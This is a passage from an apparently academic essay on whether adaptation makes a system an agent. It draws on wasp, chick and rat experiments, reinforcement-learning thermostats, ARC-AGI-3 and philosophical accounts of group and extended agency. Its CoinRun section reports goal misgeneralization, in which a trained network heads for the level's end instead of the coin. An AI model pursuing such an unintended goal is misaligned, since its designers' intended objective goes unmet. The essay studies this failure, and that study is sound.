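MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's four types of creature to show that adaptation comes in degrees. Darwinian creatures adapt by evolution, Skinnerian creatures by experience, Popperian creatures by planning, and Gregorian creatures by learning from others. The types are named after Charles Darwin, B. F. Skinner, Karl Popper and Richard Gregory. Jerking away from pain is a Darwinian reflex because, if it became harmful, our descendants might have a different reflex but ours would stay the same. On this scale, proper agents start with Skinnerian creatures. The composite of animal and evolution is needed only for Darwinian creatures, since in the other three the living animal does the adapting.

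Researchers have tested where some animals fall on this scale by changing the outcome of an action and watching whether the animal keeps performing the action.

### The wasp and the cricket

A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket and stores it in a burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in, comes out and drags it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the version that Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never pulled it straight in. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name *Sphex*, for behaviour that looks intelligent but is purely mechanical.

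The evidence that the wasp is an ideal Darwinian creature was mixed from the start, as Keijzer found when he traced the anecdote to its source (*The Sphex story*, 2013). The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had repeated the trick forty times with one wasp, which never learned. When he tried it on another colony of the same species, the wasps began dragging their crickets straight in after two or three attempts. At a third site, the wasp he tested also never learned. Fabre, who believed that God had created each species with its instincts, treated the cleverer wasps as exceptions. The engineer whose 1963 book spread the story among cognitive scientists mentioned only the first wasp.

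Later studies also found both outcomes. Gerard Baerends got one species to repeat the visit up to twenty times before the wasps stopped, while Walter Teschner got only three or four repeats from a related species. Jane Brockmann ran the most careful test, moving the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen places up to 8 centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps went back inside all fifteen times. Ten stopped repeating the visit and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

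A wasp that breaks out of the loop may only appear to be adapting in use. She could have inherited the rule "if the prey has moved several times, drag it straight in". She would then be following one fixed policy throughout, as a thermostat does when it switches from on to off. If she were learning from the trick, we would expect her to break out sooner the next time. But when the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on several days, she went back inside seven times on the last day before dragging her grasshopper in, more than on either of the earlier days they describe.

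The best evidence that a wasp can change her policy comes from one that Teschner watched on a steep sandy slope. Six times she brought a caterpillar up to her burrow, and each time it got away from her as she turned round. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, hauled it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. Teschner thought the wasp had found a new method. But this is only one wasp, and nobody knows whether her ancestors had inherited the same trick for slopes.

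The repeated visits may also be more sensible than they look. Some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so they need to go in again each time they fetch the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again helped to stop the prey getting stuck in the tunnel. If so, the visits suit the conditions in which wasps evolved, and Everitt's description fits the twelve wasps that never broke out of the routine. Their routine would have been different if it had affected their ancestors differently, but nothing that happened during the test changed it.

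### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, reversed the usual effect of walking toward food for some hungry young chicks. He put 40 chicks, one at a time, in a straight alley with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick whenever it walked. If a chick walks a distance x toward the cup and the cup moves kx, the gap between them changes by (k − 1)x. For half of the chicks, k was ½, so walking toward the food closed the gap at half the usual rate. For the others, k was 2, so each step toward the food moved it one step further away, and a chick could reach it only by walking in the opposite direction.

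In each half, ten chicks saw only the cup move and ten saw all their visible surroundings move with it. Every chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute in each to reach the food.

| What moved | Trials in which the chick reached the food, k = ½ | Trials in which the chick reached the food, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 99% | 35% |
| All visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

Some of the chicks with k = 2 ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell, so their failure wasn't due to slowness or lack of interest. When Hershberger turned the machine off on the last day, all four groups reached the food in at least 96% of trials. He concluded that a chick approaches things by negative feedback. It picks something to get closer to and moves its legs in whatever way normally makes that thing look bigger. Doubling the cup's movement turned this into positive feedback,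 as the cooler does for the thermostat, so the chick drove its food away.

Chick No. 3 did much better than the others. He was in the group whose surroundings all moved, but he reached the food in all but six of his last 60 trials. He stood sideways with his head up, apparently looking at a piece of shiny tape above the cup, and sidestepped until the tape was in front of him. Then he lowered his head and ate. If he stopped too early or too late, he saw the cup and chased it, driving it away as the others did, but he soon gave up and went back to sidestepping.

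Whether this counts as adaptation in use depends on whether we are asking about the chick or about one of his responses. A policy covers everything a system does with what it observes, and No. 3 was now doing something that worked, so the chick adapted. His way of approaching food did not, and Hershberger wrote that such chicks "reorganized their task, rather than themselves", since the faulty response was still there whenever No. 3 put his head down.

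The other chicks' ten days of failure do not show that they were unable to adapt, because they may have been adapting slowly. They had grown up in small cages with little practice at walking, and they were two weeks old when the experiment ended. Hershberger acknowledged that the theory he was testing allows an animal to rebuild a faulty control loop if it lives long enough. The cup-only chicks improved at first by walking to where the cup would meet them, but then they began to turn toward the food too early and succeeded less often.

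### Rats whose food has gone bad

The chicks faced a change in what their actions did. Another test for adaptation is to keep the action's effect the same and change how much the animal wants it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and the rest an aversion to the other food. This is usually done by injecting the rat after it eats with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no food for it.

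In both experiments, rats made averse to the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than rats made averse to the free food. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a stronger aversion in one group doesn't explain the difference.

If pressing had produced the now-disliked food during the test, the rats could have learned to stop by trial and error. Because it produced no food, they had to combine what they already knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. The comparison between the two groups also resembles the checks Kenton and colleagues use to find out what an agent cares about for its own sake. A rat should press less if it no longer wants what the lever brings, but it has no reason to press less if the food that changed in value doesn't depend on the lever.

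This is clearly adaptation in use, by a rat within its own lifetime. The rats also did more than a simple Skinnerian creature could, because they pressed the lever less before any press had turned out badly. Whether they were planning is less certain. Adams and Dickinson discussed their results in terms of whether the food forms part of the associations that a rat learns. A rat might press less merely because the lever reminds it of a food that now disgusts it. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, argue that flexible behaviour is not enough for thought, since even bacteria have some, and that a thinking creature must be able to detach itself from the present and consider what would happen in other circumstances. The lever test doesn't show that rats can do this.

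The rat's information can also be out of date, just as an engineer can have the wrong specification sheet. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained rats to press for an unfamiliar food when they were full, and then tested them when they were hungry. Hunger made no detectable difference to their pressing unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. The rats' policy depended on how good the food had been when they last tried it, which may differ from how good it would be now.

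These experiments are also a better reply to DiFrisco and Gawne than the reflex is. Two rats can press a lever at the same rate for the same food, yet when the food goes bad, one may press less while the other carries on. If we say that only the first rat presses *for* the food, we can predict this difference before anyone runs the test. DiFrisco and Gawne could still say, correctly, that learning mechanisms explain the difference, but we can make the prediction about the rat alone, without adding the evolution of rats.

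A rat that keeps pressing has what psychologists call a *habit*. López, Soto and Bura (2016) describe the suggestion that, with enough training, pressing becomes an automatic response to the sight of the lever and no longer depends on the food's value. They cite a 1982 study by Adams as evidence for this and a 2002 study as evidence against it, so the amount of training may not determine whether a habit forms. How the rats earn food also seems to matter. Habits are more common when food comes for the first press after a certain time, so that pressing faster earns little extra, than when it comes after a certain number of presses.

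### Driving to the old office

Suppose a woman has driven to the same office for ten years, and her firm moves across town. She reads the new address in an email on Friday and looks up the route on Sunday. On Monday morning she sets off thinking about a meeting and drives to the old car park.

This one woman has all four of Dennett's levels: inherited reflexes, a routine built up by experience, a plan for the new route, and a new address that someone else told her. She had known the address since Friday, but it had changed only her plan. While she was thinking about something else, her driving did not respond to the move, just as the thermostat does not respond to the cooler.

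If the system is the routine, its creation process is the woman's own past learning. The routine failed to adapt, but she would have learned a different one if the office had been somewhere else, so the routine together with that learning passes the test. This is adaptation by redesign. If the system is the woman, she made a mistake on Monday, turned the car round, and a few weeks later was driving to the new office without thinking about it. This is adaptation in use. Both descriptions cover the same drives, so for a habit there is no sharp line between the two kinds of adaptation. Which one applies depends on where we draw the boundary of the system and on whether we look at one morning or a month.

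We readily say that the routine and whatever corrects it belong to one person, even though the routine alone is as rigid as a thermostat. A defender of the composite could argue that the thermostat and its engineers belong to one agent in the same way.

One reason is that the commuter experiences the consequences of her mistakes. She sees the empty car park, minds being late, and changes the same routine that went wrong. The engineers may never hear about the cold room, and if they do, they will probably change only next year's model. They also don't need the thermostat, and it has no control over them.

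Noticing and correcting mistakes can't be the whole difference between the commuter's routine and the thermostat, because a householder who feels cold and turns the dial also notices a mistake and corrects the thing that made it. We would normally describe her as a person using a device. The commuter's routine is more closely tied to the commuter than the thermostat is to the householder. It developed as she drove to the office for her own reasons, and on Dretske's account learning of this kind is what makes a reason the learner's own. The routine also works through the same eyes and hands that she uses to correct it, while the thermostat has its own sensor and would keep responding to the room's temperature if the householder moved out.

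Still, a habit can belong to someone who cannot correct it. A man who has bitten his nails for thirty years may notice every time, dislike the result and want to stop, yet keep biting them. Nobody concludes that someone else is doing the biting. He may eventually paint his nails with a bitter varnish to make biting them unpleasant, and he is then managing his own habit much as the householder manages her thermostat.

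## Training processes and trained policies

A habit like the commuter's stays open to change, so it is hard to say when the learning has ended. Machine learning usually has a clearer end. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward that reflects how well it is doing, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Engineers later turn off the adjusting and use the result, called a policy. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They say the policy itself is generally not an agent, because it stays the same whatever effects its actions have.

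### A thermostat that learns by trial and error

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit without being given a rule. It observes the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and gets a reward of 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts it settles on a rule such as "on below 70, otherwise off".

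Suppose the room gains one degree a minute when the heater is on and loses one when it is off. If the room starts at 65, the learned rule brings it to 68 in the third minute and keeps it near 70 from then on, so the thermostat scores 18 points in 20 minutes.

Only the policy changes during training. In a program this simple, the policy could be a table listing the probability of switching on at each temperature, and training raises the probabilities of actions that led to more reward. In larger systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine which output it gives for each input. Once training ends, the table or the weights stay fixed, and the thermostat no longer needs a reward, because the reward was used only to adjust the policy.

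Suppose the device is instead a cooler and the weather is hot, so the room loses a degree a minute when the device is on and gains one when it is off. If the engineers make this change before training, the thermostat starts with the same random switching, learns "off below 70, otherwise on", and again earns 18 points. If they make it after training, the old rule keeps the cooler on, and in 20 minutes the room drops from 65 degrees to 45 and the thermostat earns nothing. As with the designed thermostat, the result depends on whether the change comes before or after the policy is fixed.

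In one respect, the training process is a better candidate for an agent than a design office, because the learning thermostat detects the cooler from the room's temperature, while somebody has to tell the engineers about it. The thermostat also remains the same program when it changes its rule during learning, so a single thing has clearly adapted. But retraining often means that the engineers start again with a new random table, and then it is unclear whether a single thing has adapted.

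A running training process can also fail to adapt. Suppose someone swaps the devices when training is nearly over. The thermostat can learn that "off" now works better in a cold room only by trying it there. If the probability of trying it has already fallen to zero, the thermostat will never learn this, even though learning is still switched on.

Training can also contain more than one agent. Many methods divide the learner into an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as trying to choose whatever the critic rates highest, and the critic as trying to match its ratings to the actual rewards. The critic responds to the device directly, but the actor responds only to the critic's ratings, so it has no reason to act differently if the device changes and the ratings stay the same. The two algorithms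 therefore find two agents with different utilities. A coarser model that leaves out the critic has one agent that pursues reward, and Kenton and colleagues regard this as an accurate description of the same system.

### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of a failure that shows why the difference between a training process and its product matters. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points.

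During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so they varied in other ways and the network could not succeed by memorising a route. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps of training. After training, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places that the player could reach. The network still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

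They then trained other networks with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

A little variety in training does not always stop a network from relying on an unintended cue. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner during training, and the network learned to go to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a small region near the corner during training, the network still relied on location to some extent until the region was quite large.

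### Which goal predicts the policy

If we treat the levels, the reward and the training in CoinRun as one system and apply the causal test, the coin is that system's utility, and reaching the end of the level is only a way to get it. Training with coins in varied places gives a different policy, and so would training with a reward for something else. If reaching the end of the level no longer helped to get the coin, training would stop producing policies that head there.

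This is the wrong goal for predicting what the trained network will do when the coin is somewhere else. "Move right" predicts it much better. To test whether the network was heading for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The network reached the end 114 times and went through the wall every time.

The critic, meanwhile, had learned to give its highest ratings just before the wall. In 950 images from the game, its ratings did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The same training run had therefore produced an actor that kept going right and a critic that favoured the wall, although the only reward was for coins.

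The network's behaviour was much closer to moving right than to collecting coins, but "move right" isn't a perfect description either. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a player that couldn't see the coin would miss it on the way to the end, and the trained network missed it somewhat less often.

Such a gap can arise when two rules do equally well throughout training. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, just as "on when cold" and "always on" work equally well in a room that is never hot. Kenton and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming that an agent's policy is best in every situation it might face. CoinRun training did not meet that assumption, because it included no levels where the two rules differ.

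We can use the goal of reaching the coin to predict what kind of policy the engineers will get if they change the training levels, and the goal of moving right to predict what the network they already have will do. Kenton and colleagues were concerned about situations that a system's designers didn't foresee. A moved coin is a harmless example, and the composite's goal gives the wrong prediction in this case.

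Langosco and colleagues also tested policies with the method of Laurent Orseau and colleagues, the formal relative of the intentional stance that Kenton and colleagues criticised. In a small grid, the method compares two explanations of a policy's path: that the policy is heading for a particular square, or that it is following an arbitrary rule. One policy always went to the square where the goal had been during training, even after the goal had moved. The method assigned this policy a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as for a policy that found the goal wherever it was. It assigned a probability of 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

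A frozen policy that pursues the wrong goal is an agent by this method but not by the causal definition, because it wouldn't change if its actions had different effects. Langosco and colleagues didn't reverse the controls in CoinRun, but their network was *feedforward*, so it kept no memory of earlier inputs. If the button for moving right had started moving the player left, the network couldn't have used its last few moves to work this out. A system can therefore have a goal that predicts what it does without being an agent in the causal sense.

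### What can change when the weights don't

Many systems use what they have observed since they started running, so their behaviour can change while their weights stay fixed. The argument so far has ignored this, which is reasonable for a network without memory. Suppose engineers train a thermostat in thousands of houses, half with heaters and half with coolers, and let it remember what happened each time it turned the device on or off. It could learn to turn the device on for a minute, see which way the temperature goes, and then use the rule that suits the device. It would then run a cooler correctly after a minute or two, even though its weights would be the same in every house.

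Whether the thermostat with a memory has changed its policy depends on what counts as a policy. If a policy maps everything the thermostat has observed to what it does, then the policy stayed the same and gave different outputs for different histories. If a policy maps the current temperature to a switch position, then the policy changed after the first minute. This is the old difficulty that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A defender of the strict reading could say that this thermostat is no more an agent than an ordinary one that switches from on to off.

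An example in Kenton and colleagues' appendix is evidence against the strict reading. Their bandit algorithm, which learns which slot machine to play, is also a fixed program. Only its stored information about earlier choices and rewards changes between rounds, and that is enough for the later policy to respond to the reward mechanism. A network with fixed weights and a memory works the same way, with the weights in place of the code. If the bandit algorithm is an agent, then fixed weights can't disqualify a trained network from being one.

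Kenton and colleagues hedged their claim with "most" and "in general". The claim holds for the CoinRun network and for a thermostat with a finished table. For a system with memory, we have to find out whether it responds to changes in the effects of its actions.

If the thermostat wipes its record every night, it will have to relearn each morning what its device does, whereas a person who discovered the cooler on Monday would still know about it on Tuesday. An experimenter who watched the thermostat for a whole day would see it adapt, but one who watched only the first minute of each day would see the same behaviour every time.

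A network can also keep learning after training, even without a reward. *CoinRun* describes a network that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, though it received no reward information there, and reports that it generalised to the correct goal. The weights of such a network aren't frozen, so the claim about frozen policies doesn't apply to it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games without instructions, comes closer to testing whether a model can find out what its actions do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, lists exploration, forming a model of the environment, inferring the goal and planning among the abilities the benchmark measures. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) calls this adaptivity within a task, because the player acts, observes the consequences and reasons from them. In the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks,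 the model instead sees a few worked examples of a puzzle and has to give one more answer.

The player has to work out the rules and goals by playing. According to *VISTA* (2026), a game has several levels that share the same mechanics, but later levels add new objects, layouts or constraints, so the player has to retain what it has learned and keep learning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing for the first time. Matching the human number earns full credit for a level, using more earns partial credit, and not finishing earns none. Later levels count for more.

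AI systems have improved quickly at these games. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described its benchmark as the only known general test of AI agents that was still unsaturated, meaning the best systems were not yet close to full marks. By October, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study that recorded people thinking aloud as they played, reported that agents built on language models were rapidly closing the gap with people.

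*VISTA* tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's 25 public games. Companies normally don't change a model's weights while customers are using it. If the weights stayed fixed here, anything the models learned about a game while playing had to be in the record of earlier moves and screens that they could consult. It would then be more accurate to attribute the adaptation to the model and its record together than to the weights.

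When a company replaces a model with one that plays better, that is adaptation by redesign, while a model's adjustments during a game are adaptation in use. A single score doesn't distinguish between them, because a model could do well by working out an unfamiliar game or because its makers had trained it on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that earlier benchmarks became easier to overfit as companies expanded their training data to target them.

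A high score doesn't require learned weights either. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program with no training. It keeps a map of the game states it has visited and the actions it has tried in each, and heads for the nearest untried action. On a preview of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels and did much better than the language models of the time. The search rule never changes, but the program updates its map as it plays, so its route depends on what its earlier actions did. This is a simple form of adaptation during use, though it needs many attempts where a person might guess a game's rule after two.

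What a player has understood can be hard to tell from the moves alone. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* points out that someone who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or sticking to a mistaken belief. Observers of the digger wasp had the same trouble telling whether it had learned anything or was following one inherited rule.

As these papers describe it, ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests whether a player can discover effects it doesn't already know. The thermostat's problem is a bit different, since the swap reverses an effect that its rule relied on. Hershberger's chicks faced the same problem when walking toward food began to drive the food away. A closer test would let a model master a game, then reverse the controls without telling it or changing how the game looked. If the model soon began pressing the opposite buttons, it would have had to notice that its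 actions now had different effects, because nothing on the screen could have led it to recognise a different game.

### Why adaptation takes a model of the world

Richens and Everitt, who had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent that does well under a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The better the agent does, the more accurate the model must be. Similarly, a person who can control a room's temperature with any device you give them presumably knows something about heating and cooling.

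The idea behind the proof is that we can infer what an agent has learned from the points at which its best choice changes. Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. She can't see the weather first, and being wrong is equally bad either way. It rains on 80% of days, but we don't know that. We tell her that a machine will keep the sky dry on a certain share of days, chosen at random, and we gradually raise the share. She should stop taking the umbrella when the share rises above 37.5%, because the chance of rain then falls below a half (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). If we see her switch at 37.5%, we can work backwards to find that it normally rains on 80% of days.

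Richens and Everitt do this with many variables and many kinds of change. They show that for almost all decision problems of the sort they consider, one can use the complete set of best policies to work out how all the variables that bear on the utility affect one another, and by how much. If the policies are only nearly the best, one can recover an approximate model, whose errors shrink as the policies improve. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for the changed environments.

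The proof doesn't cover the thermostat, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that in turn affects the utility. That holds for deciding whether to take an umbrella, which has no effect on the weather, but a thermostat changes the room's temperature by turning on a heater. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

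*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a later result, in which actions do change the environment. Here the agent is a policy that takes in the history so far and a goal, and outputs an action. The goals can have many steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The paper proves that if such a policy succeeds nearly as often as possible at goals with enough steps, one can recover from the policy the probability that each action leads to each outcome.

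Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together and observe which one it pursues. For example, the mouse on the icy floor moves the way it intends with probability 0.75. We could ask it either to make one kind of first move and then slip at most 20 times in 100 steps, or to make a different first move and then slip more than 20 times. A mouse that knows how slippery the ice is will choose the second goal. If we raise the limit, it will switch to the first at around 25, which shows how slippery the floor is.

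The longer the goals an agent can manage, the more exactly one can recover the model. If *P* is the true probability, *n* the number of steps and δ the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the mouse, with *P* = 0.75 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.06 if the mouse does as well as possible. If it succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to only 0.09. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

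Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's policy, even if that policy is the best possible. The agent only has to choose the action more likely to work right now, so it doesn't need to track how one thing leads to another. An ordinary thermostat isn't covered either, since it has one built-in goal and cannot take a new one.

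This later result covers new goals, not altered effects. It assumes that the probabilities never change, so a mouse could meet its conditions and still not know what to do on a different floor. Richens and colleagues show that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with a new goal. For example, a room's temperature and its thermometer reading may always rise together. If nothing disturbs them, an agent could reach any combination the room allows without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know once someone started warming the thermometer with their hand.

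### Where the model has to be

These results could apply to the thermostat alone or to the thermostat together with whoever would have built it differently. Richens and Everitt define adaptation broadly, as pursuing a goal competently in a changed environment, whether by applying what was learned in training or by retraining there, so a retrained thermostat counts as having adapted.

But their result about agents concerns a single policy that receives a description of the change and has to act well immediately, without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. An agent that works out for itself what has changed must know at least as much. In both cases the causal model is in the agent, in the sense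 that one can recover it from the agent's policy.

If engineers retrain a system for each environment, no single trained policy has to contain the causal model. The proof assumes a good policy for each changed environment, but it doesn't matter whether one system supplies them all or engineers train a new one each time. Richens and Everitt discuss the second case as transfer learning, where engineers use data from some environments to get a policy for another. They conclude that it must then be possible to work out the causal model from the combined training data for all the environments.

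The learned thermostats fit this description, even though the proof doesn't strictly cover them. The engineers have one record of a room with a heater and one of a room with a cooler, which together show what each device does. The thermostat trained with the heater contains only the rule "on below 70, otherwise off". Someone who knew that it worked well could guess that its device warms the room, but could learn nothing from it about coolers. So when a composite adapts by retraining, the knowledge needed to adapt may be entirely in the creation process.

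In the later result by Richens and colleagues, the agent is a single policy, with no retraining or redesign, and that policy must contain the model however it was trained. A network that adapts while its weights stay fixed is closer to the doctor than to the learned thermostats. Its makers gave it the ability to adapt, but it can't go back to the training data when the controls change, so whatever it needs to know must be in its weights or in what it has observed since it started.

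Containing a model in this sense may be a weak condition. Suppose a thermostat has a selector on the back marked "heater" and "cooler", and a table with the right rule for each. Once an installer sets the selector, the thermostat can control either device, and one can work out from its table which of them warms the room. The thermostat is still as mechanical as Block's table of conversations. Richens and colleagues say that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

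A training process doesn't need a model in advance either. When the learning thermostat is first connected to a cooler, neither the thermostat nor its engineers need a model of what the cooler does, because the thermostat can try different switch positions and learn which ones earn a reward. Learning this way leaves the room at the wrong temperature for many hours, and a comparable period of errors would do the doctor's patients too much harm.

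## What would make a maker and its product a single agent

When engineers retrain a thermostat to run a cooler, the knowledge needed for the change may be entirely in their records. The engineers and the thermostat could still be parts of one agent, just as a commuter's driving routine is part of her. Whether they are depends on what unites the parts of an agent. Philosophers have proposed answers for living things, for people who think with the help of equipment, and for organised groups. None of these proposals was meant to settle the thermostat case, so they are a fair test of it.

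### What a bacterium has that a thermostat lacks

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for the simplest kind of agent.

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings, so it doesn't need an observer to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system actively changes how it interacts with its surroundings, at least some of the time.
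- **Normativity.** The system acts according to goals or norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, it drives its own movement, and it will die if it doesn't eat. A kitten whose mother pulls it close to warm it up fails the second condition, because the mother moves it. A person with a Parkinson's tremor fails the third, because the tremor comes from their own body but serves no goal.

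An ordinary thermostat meets at most the second condition, because it changes how the heater affects the room. It fails the first because people decide where it ends. They could count the wires or the heater as part of it, and nothing in the thermostat determines which is correct. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that people give an artefact its identity, whereas an organism's identity is its own. The thermostat also fails the third condition, since its owner chose 20 degrees and a cold room does it no harm. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still distinguishes agents, which have goals, from other systems, which have equilibria.

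Counting a thermostat and its engineers as one system does little to make it an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, keeps at least one other going, and would run down without the rest. The network doesn't have to be alive, and an engineering firm might roughly qualify. Sales pay the engineers' wages, and the engineers design what the firm sells. But a thermostat the firm has sold is outside this network. The firm already has its money, the thermostat runs on electricity from someone else, and either could carry on without the other. A thermostat that works only while its owner pays the firm a monthly fee would come closer, because the firm keeps it running and it keeps the fees coming in.

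Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, objected that the verdict on the kitten depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If the system is the whole cat family, the movement starts inside it and the family seems to meet all three conditions. He conceded in a footnote that a mother and her kittens may be a poor candidate for a self-maintaining system. One could also draw the boundary around the thermostat and its engineers, but they are a worse candidate than the cats, because the engineers don't know that the room exists and so can't respond to it the way a mother cat can respond to a kitten that is cold now.

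Responding to one another isn't enough to make a group one agent either. Cummins is willing to see agency in a single tennis player and in a doubles team, but not in all four players in a doubles match together. He doesn't explain why, but an obvious reason is that the two teams are trying to beat each other, even though all four players respond to one another throughout the match.

### Otto's notebook

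In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that equipment can be part of a person's thinking. In their main example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He decides to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers think that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that his belief about the address is therefore partly in the notebook.

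In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers count a person and their equipment as one cognitive system only if the two interact in both directions and both play an active part in what is happening now. Taking the equipment away should make the person do worse, just as losing part of their brain would. The equipment must also generally be there when the person needs it.

Clark and Chalmers contrast their view with an older idea about how the outside world affects our minds. What a woman means by "water" may depend on the liquid around her when she learned the word, even if she now lives on a planet with a different liquid that looks the same. But the first liquid is at the far end of a long causal chain and has no effect on what she does today. A thermostat's engineers are at the far end of a similar chain.

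In a variation on Otto's case, Twin Otto is the same as Otto from the skin inward, but his notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks to the wrong place. Changing only the notebook changes his behaviour. But if an engineer changes her mind today about the best way to control a cooler, the thermostat she designed ten years ago works as before, so she isn't part of the loop that controls the room. That loop consists of the thermostat, the device it controls and the room. If anyone's mind extends into the thermostat, the householder's is a better candidate than the engineer's, because the thermostat senses the cold and turns on the heating for the householder.

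Even a good two-way connection may not be enough. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse supporters of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a thinker's mental processes because it interacts with the thinker. Some defenders answer that the whole system must also be able to criticise its own work. Twin Otto could do this by noticing that there is no museum on 51st Street and crossing out the address. A thermostat and its absent engineers have no comparable way to notice that the room is getting colder when it should be getting warmer.

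### How a firm can disagree with its engineers

Companies and committees are a more promising model, since they consist of separate people from the start. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent has representations of how things are, motivations that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. One of their examples is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. By this standard, a thermostat on a heater is almost an agent by itself, because its bent metal strip represents the temperature and its dial specifies the target.

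It is harder for a group to have views of its own. Suppose three engineers are deciding whether their firm should sell a new thermostat. They all agree that it should if and only if the sensor is accurate and the switch is safe.

| | Is the sensor accurate? | Is the switch safe? | Should we sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Third engineer | No | Yes | No |
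| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each engineer's views are consistent. If the firm adopts the majority view, it will believe the thermostat meets both requirements and still refuse to sell it. The firm could instead vote only on the first two questions and derive the third answer from those two. It would then sell the thermostat even though two of its three engineers think it shouldn't. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's views can't be worked out question by question from its members' views, and that a well-organised group can therefore be an agent in its own right. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also allow that an organised group can consist of agents and be an agent itself.

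The firm's procedure combines what different people know into one set of views that the firm can act on. No such procedure connects the firm to a thermostat it sold years ago. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat registers that the room is cold, and the firm's engineers know what rule a cooler needs. Controlling the room properly takes both pieces of information, but nothing combines them. The firm may be an agent, and the thermostat may be a very simple one, but they don't act on a shared view of the room.

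### Four conditions

These accounts differ about what an agent is, but we can take four conditions of unity from them.

1. **Results return.** Information about what the product's actions achieve gets back to whatever can change its policy.
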